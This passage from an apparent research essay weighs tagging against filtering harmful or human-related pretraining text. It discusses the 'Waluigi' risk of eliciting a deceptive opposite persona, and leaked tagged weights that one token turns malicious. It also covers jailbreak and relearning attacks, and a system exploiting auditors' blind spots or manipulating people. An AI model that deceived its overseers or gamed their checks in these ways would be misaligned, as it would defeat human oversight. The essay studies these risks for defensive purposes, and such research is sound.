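But the simulation is only approximate. Andreas quotes a model from 2022 that wrote about someone who had never eaten grilled cheese before her mother died, even though her mother had always made it for her as a child. No single author with coherent beliefs would write that. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the example shows that fluent text alone doesn't prove there is a consistent author behind it.

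### When further training leaves one voice

Most people only use models that have gone through post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training gives a model a single voice whose personality no longer depends much on the context, so the model stops being a mixture of people. In their comparison, pretrained models fitted human text better and gave more varied replies than post-trained ones. If post-training merges all the authors into one character, the flagged author might disappear along with the rest.

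Marks and colleagues at Anthropic defend a different account, the persona selection model. They argue that a network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They treat each training example as evidence about what sort of character would give that answer. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's program is probably malicious in other ways, which would explain why training on insecure code can make a model hostile in general. If the customer asks for insecure code, supplying it is little evidence of the writer's character, which would explain why inoculation prompts work.

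They also cite evidence that methods for splitting a network's activity into separate features usually still work after post-training, with the features keeping similar meanings. When researchers activate some features that respond to sarcasm or secrecy in human writing, the Assistant shows the same trait. Asked why humans crave sugar, one of Anthropic's assistants referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as though it were drawing on the human authors it had learned from.

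Marks and colleagues do not claim that their model is complete, and the shared features show only that the components of other characters remain, not that the characters themselves do. The evidence that other characters disappeared is no stronger. Kang and colleagues asked post-trained models to continue a conversation as the user, and the answers show that other voices had become hard to reach by that method. Arora and colleagues measured a lower prior for harmful behaviour after alignment training, which also suggests selection rather than removal.

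The work on truthfulness can be read as evidence for either merging authors or selecting one. Joshi and colleagues think that truthful training makes the network map whatever persona it infers to the truthful one, which sounds like merging. But training on a fifth of the questions gave the same result as training on four fifths. Such quick learning suggests that the training redirected the network to something it already had, and it gives no reason to think that the untruthful authors were gone.

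Any merging would come from post-training, not from the tags. A developer who hopes for it would have to show that the flagged author can no longer be brought back, and that author's absence from ordinary conversation doesn't show this.

### The good character's opposite

The "Waluigi effect", named after Luigi's crooked counterpart in Nintendo's video games, is the conjecture that training a model to play a sharply defined good character makes it easier to elicit that character's opposite. One reason to believe it is that reversing a precise idea of good behaviour gives a precise idea of bad behaviour. Another is that deceivers act kindly until they have a reason not to. Kind words fit an honest character and a deceptive one equally well, but betrayal fits only the deceptive one, so it seems that a conversation can shift from the honest character to the deceptive one but not back.

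Harm tags seem especially vulnerable to the first problem, because the two tokens differ in only one respect. A reader commenting on the forum summary by Korbak and colleagues worried that someone might set the "good/evil switch" to evil. One suggestion was to delete the "bad" token before releasing the model, so that anyone who wanted it would have to rediscover it. The bad behaviour might also return by accident, as it did for Dubiński and colleagues when instructions with the opposite meaning brought it back.

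The second reason is weaker than it looks, at least for an ideal model writing on its own. Suppose 1 percent of clean documents contain a character who is friendly at first and later turns cruel. The model's own texts then contain such a turn 1 percent of the time, because they match the clean documents. A long friendly stretch lowers the probability of a turn, since a two-faced character would probably have shown himself by then. This match isn't guaranteed when a user writes part of the text, because the user can supply the first sign of a turn, or when a conversation runs longer than any document in the training data.

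Minder and colleagues found that all of their models trained on reflections resisted attacks better, on average over eight sets of tests, than the ordinary and filtered models. This counts against the conjecture that training a good character makes its opposite easier to elicit. If it did, the models with the most carefully written good character should be easier to attack. The result doesn't refute the conjecture, because the largest model had only three billion parameters and the attacks aimed to get help with harmful requests, not to bring out an anti-assistant. The weaker claim, that the opposite character can still be elicited, already follows from training a model on both tags.

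### The tagging argument without simulators

The first four steps of the tagging argument hold even if the simulator view is wrong and a network contains only a vast number of separate habits, with nothing that corresponds to a person. Those steps depend only on the loss and on how a program samples text from fixed weights.

If the habits are separate, we would lose the predictions about situations in which the flagged author never appeared. A tag for insults would bring up insults, but we couldn't use it to predict how the same author would plan a burglary or answer a medical question. Nested authors would matter less, too. The network would still have to predict the threat quoted in a court report, but it could do so with different habits from those it uses for threats on a forum, so filtering out the forum would remove more. The arithmetic results of Joshi and colleagues are evidence against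 complete separation, but only in very small networks with very simple agents.

This view could also be incomplete. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network might have some agency of its own apart from the Assistant, like an actor who plays a part for private reasons. If it did, the problem would be in the third step. The clean tag would no longer determine which distribution the text comes from, because the output could also depend on the network's own aims. Training on the flagged text would still have changed the weights.

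## In what sense a trained network contains the flagged author

Training on flagged text changes a network's weights, but these are just numbers, and nobody can identify an author by reading them. The claim that the network contains the flagged author is a prediction about how it will do on some test. Researchers use at least four kinds of test, and a network can pass one and fail another.

| Sense of "contains" | Test | Does the loss argument predict it? |
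|---|---|---|
| Writing | Give the network the flagged tag and compare what it writes, or its loss on new flagged text, with the real author | Yes, as far as the network fits its data |
| Recognition | Show it a text and see whether it can tell flagged from clean | Yes, if it also learns to predict the tags; otherwise someone has to apply Bayes' rule to its probabilities |
| Relearning | Train it a little further and see how soon the behaviour returns, compared with a network that never learned it | No |
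| Representation | Look for a pattern in its internal activations that tracks the author, then change the pattern and see whether the output changes | No |

The training loss depends on the flagged author only through q(x | flagged), the probabilities the network gives to text under the flagged tag. Two networks with the same probabilities under every tag have the same loss, even if one would relearn a suppressed habit in ten steps and the other in ten thousand. The loss is also the same whether or not a classifier could find the author in the activations. Claims about how quickly a network relearns the habit, or whether its activations represent the author, therefore need separate evidence.

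Korbak and colleagues remarked informally that their models tended to write toxic text under the "bad" tag. Samples are a rough test, though, because a network can write a few convincing insults even if it has failed to learn much of the author. A stricter test is the network's loss on new flagged text, given the flagged tag. That loss is the author's entropy plus the network's divergence from the author. Nobody knows the entropy of real text, so one would have to compare the network with a second one of the same size that had specialised in flagged text. The difference between their losses would show roughly how much of the author the tagged network had failed to learn.

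### A warning token and a search

Maini and colleagues use recognition to control what a model writes. They chose the positions of their warning token at random within each unsafe passage, and of the three rates they tried (3, 5 and 10 percent), 5 percent gave the fewest successful attacks. Any position in an unsafe passage has about a 5 percent chance of holding the token, and safe text never contains it, so an ideal network predicts

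p(warning next | text so far) ≈ 0.05 · p(unsafe | text so far)

The token's probability is one twentieth of the network's estimated probability that the text is unsafe.

Safe Beam Search uses this reading while the model writes. It keeps several unfinished texts at once and extends each with its most likely next tokens. For every extended text, it checks the probability that the next token would be the warning token. It drops the half of the candidates with the highest warning probability, then keeps the few remaining ones with the highest overall probability under the model.

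In the two-author example, each document has one author, and the flagged author writes a tenth of the documents. A cruel first word raises the probability of the flagged author to 64 percent, so the probability of the warning token is about 3.2 percent. After a harmless first word, it is about 0.1 percent. If those are the only two candidates, the search drops the cruel word.

The search compares candidates only with each other, so it keeps half of them even when all of them lead somewhere harmful. But this comparison avoids a problem that a fixed alarm level would have. An unsafe passage of 100 tokens has only about a 0.6 percent chance of containing no warning, so after 100 tokens without one, an ideal network's odds that the text is unsafe fall by a factor of about 170. The readings fall as the text grows, but they fall for all candidates alike, so the ranking stays the same.

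On prompts that invite harmful completions, an ordinary model from this project complied 44 percent of the time, and the safety-trained model complied 11 percent of the time. That drop reflects the whole training recipe, including the rewritten harmful passages. In the later test, after training on safety instructions and school mathematics, the rewritten material alone lowered the success rate of attacks from 38.8 to 20.0 percent. With both the rewritten material and the warning token, the rate was about 8 percent.

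The drop from 20 to 8 percent comes closest to measuring the token's own effect. When Maini and colleagues introduced the token only in the instruction phase, the rate was about 30 percent, but they started that model from standard pretraining, so its higher rate may come partly from missing the rewritten material. All of these rates describe what a model generates under attack, so they are indirect evidence about what it recognises.

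### Recognising a text without being able to write it

In terms of odds, Bayes' rule for recognising flagged text is

p(flagged | x) / p(clean | x) = [ p(x | flagged) / p(x | clean) ] · [ P(flagged) / P(clean) ]

A recogniser needs only the ratio of the two authors' probabilities, not the probabilities themselves. Suppose the language has 1,000 cruel words, and the two authors differ only in how often they use cruel words, not in how they choose among them. The ratio is then 16 for every cruel word and 1/4.75 for every harmless one. A program that merely counts cruel words gets the odds exactly right, even without data on which of the 1,000 are common. To write like either author, it would need the frequencies of all 1,000. Most tests of recognition require even less than the ratio, because they check only whether the odds fall on the right side of a threshold.

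Recognition is therefore weaker evidence than writing, but it is worth more in a network that also writes good clean text. Rearranging the ratio gives

p(x | flagged) = ratio(x) · p(x | clean)

The clean author uses a cruel word with probability 0.05 and a harmless word with probability 0.95. Multiplying the first by 16 and dividing the second by 4.75 gives the flagged author's probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2. Someone with access to the weights could try to recover this author by running Safe Beam Search backwards, keeping the candidates most likely to produce a warning. How closely the output resembled the real author would depend on whether the network had learned accurate ratios for rare words as well as common ones.

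This trick fails if the clean author never writes anything like the flagged text. The ratio is then infinite for every flagged passage, so a network can recognise them all without learning which are common. Something close to this happens when developers remove a subject completely. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, models trained without medical text could still recognise it, but they were much worse at distinguishing words in neurology papers from words in infectious disease papers.

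Developers can also try to train a model to recognise harmful text without training it to write such text. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, keep risky passages in the training text but avoid rewarding the model for predicting them. In the kettle review, the loss would skip the insult and resume with "It boils a litre in three minutes." The model can use the insult as context for predicting that sentence, so training can still teach it to understand the insult. Their models became better at recognising toxic text without writing more of it. Minder and colleagues switched off the loss for entire documents containing harmful text, so no later sentence in those documents could train the model to understand the harmful ones.

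A network still learns something from text in its input that it isn't trained to predict. In one version of the medical experiment, the medical words stayed in the model's input but had no loss on them. In another, a placeholder hid them. The researchers then trained 1.8-billion-parameter models of both kinds on medical text until they caught up with an unfiltered model. The models trained with the words hidden needed about four times as much of this text as the others. Skipping the loss on flagged text removes the direct pressure to imitate its author, but leaves the network closer to learning the imitation than if the text had been absent.

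### What the activations show

Li and colleagues looked for toxicity inside their one-billion-parameter models with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. They trained a separate probe on each of the 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. The probes classified statements as toxic or harmless. Li and colleagues used 8,960 examples labelled by people and held back a fifth for testing.

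On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate for the model trained on the largest share of 4chan posts than for the model trained without them (95 percent confidence interval, 0.67 to 1.18 points). The difference was more noticeable among the best heads, with more heads reaching unusually high accuracy in the 4chan model. In another test, Li and colleagues listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to a probe's toxicity direction. About 11 were toxic words for the 4chan model, compared with about 6 for the model trained without 4chan posts.

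As Li and colleagues argue, this is evidence that toxic data improves the representation. But the average difference is small, so the model trained without any 4chan posts represented toxicity almost as clearly. That model was trained on cleaned web pages, which still contain some insults and a lot of writing about them. A successful probe is therefore poor evidence that a network learned from a particular flagged author.

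Their explanation for the difference is crowding. A network has more features to represent than it has dimensions to put them in, so the directions that stand for different features overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and that of any other feature. It is 0 for a direction at right angles to all the others and 1 for a direction shared with another feature. With N features in M dimensions, at least one feature must have an entanglement of

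√[ (N − M) / ((N − 1) · M) ]

or more. They trained toy networks with 12 features and 4 dimensions, for which this comes to 0.43, though the usual value in the trained networks was around 0.8. The features of a source that supplied little data were more entangled than the rest, and their entanglement dropped sharply as the source's share grew.

If language models behave the same way, a network represents a rare author mostly through directions that also serve other purposes. Such an author is still present in the network, but is hard to find and hard to remove, because any change to those directions would damage something else.

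A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses, so changing the activations is a better test than reading them. Li and colleagues did this in the 30 heads with the most accurate probes, and it made the models' output less toxic. At least in those heads, the direction affects what the models write.

### Networks that never learned to predict the text

It is hard to judge whether a network is relearning something quickly without comparing it to one that never learned it. Developers can produce such a network, at least approximately, by filtering the training text, and the results vary a great deal with what they remove.

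*Shaping capabilities* trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed their loss on medical text as the compute an unfiltered model would need to match it. The largest model trained with medical words hidden predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7000 of the compute. Removing whole documents instead gave a factor of about 30. For both methods, the factor grew with model size. The models span only about two orders of magnitude in compute, so the figure of 7000 seems to depend on extrapolating to models smaller than any in the study. Even so, it implies that the filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text worse than an unfiltered one with 61 million.

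When the researchers asked the model trained on filtered text health questions, its answers often had the form of medical advice without the content. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Filtering had removed most of the facts but little of the explanatory style, because that style is also common in clean text.

Hiding single words works better than removing documents partly because a model can learn a lot from stray fragments. According to the paper, GPT-2's developers trained it on English pages, some of which quoted a phrase or two of French, and the model still picked up basic French. A filter that judges whole documents would either keep most of these pages or remove a lot of English.

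*Deep Ignorance*, the most thorough test of relearning, compared two ways to keep models with 6.9 billion parameters from answering questions about biological weapons. One was to filter relevant material out of the training data. The other was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. Before any tampering, the two methods worked about equally well.

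Further training showed that two networks with similar answers contained very different amounts of the forbidden knowledge. When the researchers trained the models on encyclopedia articles unrelated to the subject, circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. When they deliberately trained the models on papers related to biological threats, the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected only after training.

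On questions with four options, a filtered model scored 33.9 percent, above the 25 percent expected from guessing but below the unfiltered model's 43.6. Practice on other multiple-choice questions raised both scores by about two points, so the filtered model's lower score was not due to the format. In a stricter test without options to compare, filtered models scored no better than chance. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use them, since filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer.

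Filtering does much less against toxicity and other harmful behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* examined two of the 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. After 1,218 steps of training on harmful requests and answers, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the ordinary one. It was also considerably easier to attack with a prompt that contained examples of compliance. The models were small, and the attacks were meant to elicit compliance with harmful requests rather than insults.

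The researchers propose that filtering protects against precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not against propensities such as toxicity or a willingness to comply. One reason may be that propensities take fewer bits to store. In the two-author example, the flagged author's rate of cruel words took perhaps 20 bits to store, and ignoring it added 2.75 bits to the encoding of each flagged word. In principle, eight flagged words would be enough to make learning the rate worthwhile. Real training is less efficient, but a network still learns a habit this simple quickly, whether or not it had the habit before. The relearning test can therefore show that a network lacks a body of facts, but it can barely distinguish a network that has a simple habit from one that doesn't.

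A network may also produce the unwanted material by combining things it learned from clean data. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *No Safe Dose* with text-to-image models. They trained the same model on up to eight million images, varied the share of unsafe ones, and had it produce 10,000 images each time. Nine tenths of the prompts were meant to draw out unsafe images.

| Training images labelled unsafe | Generated images judged unsafe |
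|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Even when the training set had no images labelled unsafe, the rate was nearly two thirds of its highest value. The labeller may have missed some, so Friedrich and colleagues discarded every image that any of four automatic judges had flagged. This removed 14.7 percent of the pool, but the rate fell only to 13.6 percent. Training on real photographs and other web images instead of synthetic ones raised it to 23.1 percent.

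Another explanation is the text encoder, a separate network that turns the prompt into numbers and stayed fixed throughout. Its developers had trained it elsewhere, so filtering the images could not remove what it had learned. Replacing it with an encoder designed for safety lowered the rate to 9.6 percent, which still leaves much of it unexplained. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the image generator itself is responsible because it can combine parts into new wholes. Further training on only safe images also raised the rate by 8.7 percentage points for the model with no unsafe training images.

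A picture can become unsafe through the arrangement of harmless objects. Insults also consist mostly of ordinary words, so a language model could plausibly write one from a description, though text may differ from images in this respect. With ordinary prompts, all of the image models produced about 1 percent unsafe images, regardless of their training data. As with scores under the clean tag, normal use could not show which model had learned from the unwanted material.

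### Whether it is a fault to contain the flagged author

Some researchers want the flagged author in the network. *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* argues for this in detail and proposes tagging deceit, criminality, anger and other traits separately, so that a developer could allow anger in a novel and forbid it in customer service. The program could also record the probability of each forbidden tag just before blocking it. A rising probability of the deceit tag would warn the developer that the text was heading towards deceit, for instance because a user was trying to manipulate the model.

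The proposal has a practical advantage over checking finished models for deceit. The classifiers only have to catch people who wrote on the internet in the past, and those people cannot change their behaviour to avoid detection, as a superhuman model might learn to do. But the tags must distinguish doing something from mentioning it. One commenter objected that a model barred from the "bad" tag couldn't warn anyone about a danger. The proposal's author replied that a truthful report of someone else's lie should not carry the deceit tag, because only the lie itself is deceitful.

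Another commenter pointed out that a bug or leaked weights could turn the same system into a "maximally misaligned AGI", an artificial general intelligence with the worst aims it had learned. The author largely accepted this for published weights and wrote that it would be unwise to release a model with a criminality tag. The suggested remedy was to train a second model to behave like the first with that tag permanently off, though this model would be bad at crime fiction. The author also thought that producing bad behaviour on demand, in a securely contained system, could help test other safety measures.

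If the second model trains only on text that the first writes under the clean tag, its loss has no term for flagged text, so it is in the same position as a model trained on filtered data, apart from any villains in the clean text. *Deep Ignorance* mentions a proof of concept for a similar approach by Lee and colleagues (2025), who used models of up to 500 million parameters and tested at most 500 steps of retraining. A developer who does this keeps the tagged model in-house and releases one that is closer to lacking the flagged author, and so concedes the commenter's point about leaks.

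How much a leak matters depends on what the tag marks. With a tagged model, an attacker needs only one token to bring up the flagged author. With a filtered model, an attacker who wants knowledge about biological weapons has to collect specialist texts and train on them at length. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the data would be the main obstacle, and notes that its harmless substitute cost over $200,000 to create, including the test questions. For insults or a willingness to help with crimes, a filtered model offers little resistance anyway, so tagging instead of filtering sacrifices much less protection.

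The experiments by Li and colleagues support keeping some flagged text for a different reason. Toxicity had a clearer direction in the models trained on 4chan posts, so steering activations away from that direction did less damage to general ability. They report that this gave a better balance between low toxicity and general ability than several other methods, including the two ways of tagging text with toxicity scores from *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. As the share of 4chan posts grew, the steered models' toxicity first fell and then rose.

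*Deep Ignorance* suggests that this advantage may be limited to propensities. In the medical experiment, by contrast, the model was easier to correct because it lacked the knowledge. After the same training to refuse health questions, the model with medical words hidden refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions.

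## What a design without human models requires, and what tagging gives it

A developer who only wants polite output can accept a network that still models the author whose text was tagged. A human-blind design is meant to have "no model of human beings", but that phrase can mean several things, some much less demanding than others. Which meaning matters depends on why the developer wants a human-blind design.

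### The case against modelling people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant ask safety researchers to put more work into artificial general intelligence without human models. They use "human model" to mean anything a system learns about what people want or approve of, or about how people think and behave. One example is an accurate predictor of whether people will say yes to a plan.

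Their main reason is that a human model makes it harder to check the system's work. Suppose an AI system designs a transit network for a new city, and the planners use their own judgement to check the design before building anything. If the system has no model of that judgement, a design that looks good probably is good, but a system that has learned what planners approve of may have fitted the design to their blind spots.

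Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the system's designs are good and all of those look good. If a tenth of the bad designs also look good, a design that passes inspection is good 71 percent of the time. If the system's knowledge of planners makes 60 percent of the bad designs look good, the figure drops to 29 percent. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such a system to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject. They concede that some of the problem remains without human models, because engineers who keep rejecting flawed systems may end up with one whose flaws they can't see. They expect this selection pressure to be weaker because it acts much less often.

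Bugs are another reason, because the unintended behavior a bug causes depends on what the system knows. If a bug reverses the sign of the objective, a puzzle solver becomes bad at puzzles, but a system that aims at human preferences works against them. This happened on a small scale when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on human ratings. A bug flipped the sign of the reward, and the model still wrote fluent text, but all of it was sexually explicit, which OpenAI had told its raters to mark very low.

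Kumar and Garrabrant name two more ways bugs could do harm. A system that understands people well needs only a small change to start manipulating them. And if a poorly secured system understands and cares about human values, an outsider can extract concessions from it by threatening those values.

Their last two reasons assume that modelling people can produce something like a person. A detailed enough simulation might be able to suffer, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mistreating such beings "mind crime". Parts of a system that predict people with goals might also come to pursue goals of their own, though Kumar and Garrabrant think human models increase this risk only slightly.

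Another argument for excluding human models, which is not in their post, is that it would make a system easier to inspect. Developers may one day be able to tell whether a network is representing physics or people. It would be much harder to tell an honest use of a human model from a manipulative one, because both involve predicting how someone will react. If the system should contain no human model at all, the inspector only has to check whether it has one.

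### A system that knows only science

STEM AI is a proposal for such a system. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which examine what a network computes, to check that it represents nothing outside those problems. A system that knows nothing about people should be much worse at deceiving them. It could still be valuable, since a lot of useful work, such as predicting how proteins fold, requires no knowledge of human feelings.

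Restricting a system to scientific problems does not guarantee safety, because the system could build another without that restriction. The proposal therefore has to be combined with further measures against unwanted goals. STEM AI also could not help directly with aligning later systems to human wishes, because that work is about people. It might speed up dangerous technology without making it safer, unless its developers aimed it at something like brain scanning, which could help with alignment indirectly.

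Critics of designs without human models point out that such designs give up much of human oversight. People can reward a system only for its results, such as whether a bridge stands up in a simulation, or they can also judge how it reasoned. Feedback on reasoning teaches the system a good deal about the people who give it, so a design without human models has to forgo it. The system may then develop a way of reasoning that is alien and hard to follow. This reduces the risk of manipulation but increases the risk that nobody understands the system.

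A system without human models is also less useful. Picking one behaviour out of a million takes about 20 bits of information, and when the behaviour is meant to please people, most of those bits are about people. A system with less of this information is limited to problems that somebody has already specified completely. Some of these problems matter a lot, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, which DeepMind's AlphaFold does. It is much less clear that a general assistant could work this way, or that its developers could compete with others who use human models.

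The protection may not last, either. A system somewhat better than people at science would struggle to mislead people it knew nothing about. A far more capable system, if it had goals, would have a reason to study its surroundings, including the people in them, and might learn quickly. So the case for blindness is strongest for early systems with narrow tasks. Even there, it supports only investigating a neglected option, and Kumar and Garrabrant say their arguments are not meant to be decisive.

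### Unused, unreachable or absent

A design can avoid human models in three ways. The model of people can be unused, meaning the system's output does not draw on it when the system does its job. It can be unreachable, meaning no input can activate it. Or it can be absent, meaning the weights do not contain it.

A human model that is unreachable is also unused. An absent one is nearly always unreachable, but a user can paste a psychology textbook into the prompt, and a capable system might learn enough from it to model humans. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did something similar when they correctly answered questions about a passage in their prompt. A developer who wants human models to be absent, unreachable and unused therefore also has to control what the system reads after training.

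| Reason for avoiding a human model | Weakest requirement that meets it |
|---|---|
| Independent audits | Unused, if the auditors have good grounds for believing it |
| Bugs that reverse or distort the objective | Absent |
| Bugs that lead to manipulation | Absent |
| Threats from outsiders | Unused by the objective, and out of reach of anyone who could change that |
| Mind crime | Unused, during training as well as afterwards |
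| Unexpected agents | Absent |
| Easier inspection | Absent |

This matching is an interpretation, since Kumar and Garrabrant do not divide the requirement up. For audits, only what shapes the design under review matters. However much knowledge the weights hold, it can't bias the planners' verdict if it plays no part in the design, but it is difficult to know that it played no part.

Making the human model unreachable through ordinary inputs is not enough to protect against bugs, because a bug may be in the code that restricts those inputs. Kumar and Garrabrant want every system close to the intended one to be safe, because a developer may accidentally build one of those instead. Changing a single token in a program is about as small a mistake as anyone can make, so a design that relies on the right token is close to a dangerous one.

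An outsider can't coerce a system by threatening human values if the system doesn't pursue them. Knowledge of those values in the weights is then harmless, as long as nobody can turn it into an objective. Mind crime depends on which computations run, so if stored numbers can't suffer, a human model does no harm of this kind until the system runs it. Unexpected agents could form whenever training builds a model of people, even if the finished system doesn't use that model.

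### A science corpus with a "human" tag

Training on ordinary scientific text and tagging the passages that involve people would be much easier than collecting a vast set of problems with no people in them. Suppose a labeller puts a "human" tag on every passage in a science corpus that is by or about particular people, such as letters between researchers, referee reports, biographies and psychology papers. Proofs, measurements, reaction recipes and simulation code get a "clean" tag. The developer trains a network on everything, then generates text from it only under the clean tag. Assume for now that the clean text reveals nothing about people.

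The network needs a model of people to predict the human-tagged text well. When a referee complains that a paper neglects earlier work, the next sentence is easier to predict if you suspect that the referee did that work. In a biography, a chemist stops answering a colleague's letters after losing a prize to him. In both cases, training rewards the network for anticipating wounded pride. So training on the tagged passages directly conflicts with the requirement that the network have no model of people, and the better the training works, the further the network is from meeting that requirement.

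Tagging also leaves the human model reachable. Anyone who controls the program can supply the "human" tag, and even without the tag, a few lines of a referee report may lead the language model to write as the referee would.

Tagging can meet only the weakest requirement, that audits be independent, but in theory it does so as well as filtering. An ideal tagged network writes the same clean text as an ideal filtered one, so audits of the two are equally independent. A tag would be enough if audits were the only concern and networks were ideal predictors.

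Real projects would probably lose this equality soon after pretraining. Developers would have to train a text predictor further before it could design transit systems, and people would judge some of its solutions. That training favours anything in the network that raises approval. A filtered network would have to learn what people like from the ratings alone, while a tagged one would already have a model of referees to use. No experiment has compared the two in this setting, but dormant abilities usually come back with little training, so the tagged network should start out better at pleasing its judges.

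The loss under the clean tag also doesn't measure the computation behind the output. A network could work out how a referee would react to each line of a proof, ignore the answer, and output the same probabilities as a network that never modeled the referee. This wouldn't matter for audits, but it would for mind crime. Training is even worse for mind crime, because every pass over a human-tagged passage runs whatever model of people the network has so far. If running such a model can wrong anybody, a tag that takes effect after training can't prevent the wrongs done during training.

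### How much the weights can reveal

Filtering, unlike tagging, guarantees that the final weights W contain no information about the removed text F beyond what the retained text R already contains. With filtering, W depends only on R and on random choices made in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the documents, which are unrelated to either text. Once R is fixed, W therefore varies only by chance.

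Mutual information, written I, is the average number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In these terms, the last sentence becomes

I(F; W | R) = 0

What R and W together reveal about F can be added up in either order:

I(F; R) + I(F; W | R) = I(F; W) + I(F; R | W)

The second term on the left is zero, and the last term on the right can't be negative, so

I(F; W) ≤ I(F; R)

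The weights of a filtered network provide no evidence about the removed text beyond what the retained text already provides.

Suppose a physicist's private letters contain the combination of a safe, 40 random digits (about 133 bits) that appear nowhere else. If the developer removes the letters, the weights hold none of this information. If the developer tags them instead, W depends on F as well, so the derivation fails at its first step, and only the network's capacity limits how much of the combination the weights can hold. At the two bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for facts repeated often in training, the combination would fit into fewer than 70 parameters. The network may well fail to memorise it, but tagging does not guarantee that.

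The same reasoning covers knowledge of people in general. Let H stand for the facts of human psychology. If H can affect the weights W only through the retained text R, then I(H; W) ≤ I(H; R). Kumar and Garrabrant express two of their concerns as mutual information, one between a system's outputs and its auditors' judgement, the other between its knowledge and human preferences. Filtering sets an upper bound on the second, and a developer can lower that bound by choosing a different R. Choosing cleaner text for the clean tag does not lower the bound for a tagged network, because the human-tagged text still trains it.

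The guarantee covers only information that reaches the network through its training data. If a developer trains ten filtered networks and keeps the one that does worst on the removed text, that choice can pass on up to 3.3 bits of information about the text. That is harmless if the secret is the combination to a safe, but many rounds of tuning could pass on more.

A more serious limit is that the bound restricts the information in the retained text but not a network's ability to draw conclusions from it, including conclusions no reader has noticed. If a thousand proofs together imply something about how people think, the bound does not prevent a network trained on the filtered text from learning and using it.

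### Science also has human authors

Clean text still reveals something about people. The steps that people skip in a proof show what they expect readers to find obvious, and the choice of research problems reflects what people value and fund. Kumar and Garrabrant make the same point about puzzles, which carry some information about their designers. The clean author is therefore still human, and people also appear inside clean documents.

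This reply is a strong objection to the claim that filtering produces blindness. I(H; R) is above zero for every text that a person has written, so the bound permits some model of people in the weights. Taken to its limit, though, the same reasoning rules out nearly every design. Even the idea of a "side effect", which some human-blind safety methods use, depends on a human sense of which changes in the world are worth noticing.

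So filtering and tagging differ in degree, and the size of the difference varies enormously. A small experiment shows how little filtering can achieve when the remaining text resembles what was removed. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models on two million synthetic children's stories sorted into 48 topics. A model trained without stories about deadlines and time limits still predicted them as well as an ordinary model would with 65% of its training compute, as measured by loss. It could learn most of what it needed to predict those stories from the others.

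The results for medical text were very different in *Shaping capabilities*, where hiding the medical words left the largest model only as good on medical text as an ordinary model trained with thousands of times less compute. Roland and colleagues also found that as models grow from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between filtered and ordinary models widens on removed subjects but stays small on retained ones.

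Some parts of a model of people are probably harder to keep out of a network than others. Scientific papers are full of hedging, politeness and a wish to seem original, so a network will learn these from almost any paper. Grief, jealousy and the way a particular person reacts to flattery rarely affect the wording of a proof, so a developer could remove most evidence of them from the training text. They also seem more useful for manipulation than hedging is.

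Kumar and Garrabrant write that if human modelling is a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all. A system that learns from text can't avoid it entirely, but their reasons also support limiting how much the system learns about people. A crude model of planners biases an audit less than a detailed model does, and a system that knows only how people write up measurements would be poor at manipulating them. They suggest a better starting point, a program-generated virtual environment, where an AI seems much less likely to learn about people than it would from human text and video.

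### Weights that a developer can take out

Another way to get closer to absence is to train on the tagged text but confine what the model learns from it to weights that the developer can delete. Roland and colleagues do this with a method called GRAM. Each layer of the network has a large core and several small modules, one for each restricted subject. When the network trains on a restricted subject, the core and the matching module both help predict the text. Training always updates the module but updates the core only with some probability, which was 0.3 in the story experiment. To switch off a subject, the developer removes its module.

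The label now determines which weights the text updates, whereas an ordinary tag only determines which distribution the text belongs to. On the children's stories, the network without the deadline module reached 0.61 on deadlines, about the same as the filtered model's 0.65. It kept 0.94 on the core stories, compared with 0.96 for the filtered model.

Models of 800 million parameters gave similar results for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. After removing a module, Roland and colleagues retrained the remaining network on about half a million tokens of the missing subject. It resisted relearning about as well as a filtered model and substantially better than a model put through unlearning, which is further training meant to remove an ability from a finished model. They note that an attacker with much more data could partly restore the ability even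 in a filtered model.

The bound for filtering would hold exactly for the core if restricted text never updated it and no module were active while it trained on other text. Roland and colleagues allow a little of both, because the network then learns the restricted subjects better and works better when a module is added or removed. The evidence that the core lacks restricted knowledge is therefore experimental, and the bound does not guarantee it.

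Their modules also covered narrow subjects. Each of the four had about 40 million training tokens, compared with 16 billion for the core. A module for people would have to absorb information about people that is spread thinly over the whole corpus, often in the same sentence as the science. For example, "We were surprised to find that the sample melted at 40 degrees" describes both a sample and the people watching it.

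Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Pristine Models*, faced a similar difficulty with image generators. A picture of a rifle on sand also teaches a model about sand, shadows and dark metal. They use a language model to split each caption, so that "an assault rifle" goes to a removable branch of the network and "a dark object resting on sand" goes to a branch that stays. On a large set of web images, a model trained on everything drew a restricted subject in 56.42 percent of cases when prompted for one. With the removable branch detached, the rate was 13.29 percent, compared with 5.87 percent for a model trained without the restricted images. The model with the detached branch followed harmless prompts better than the model trained without those images.

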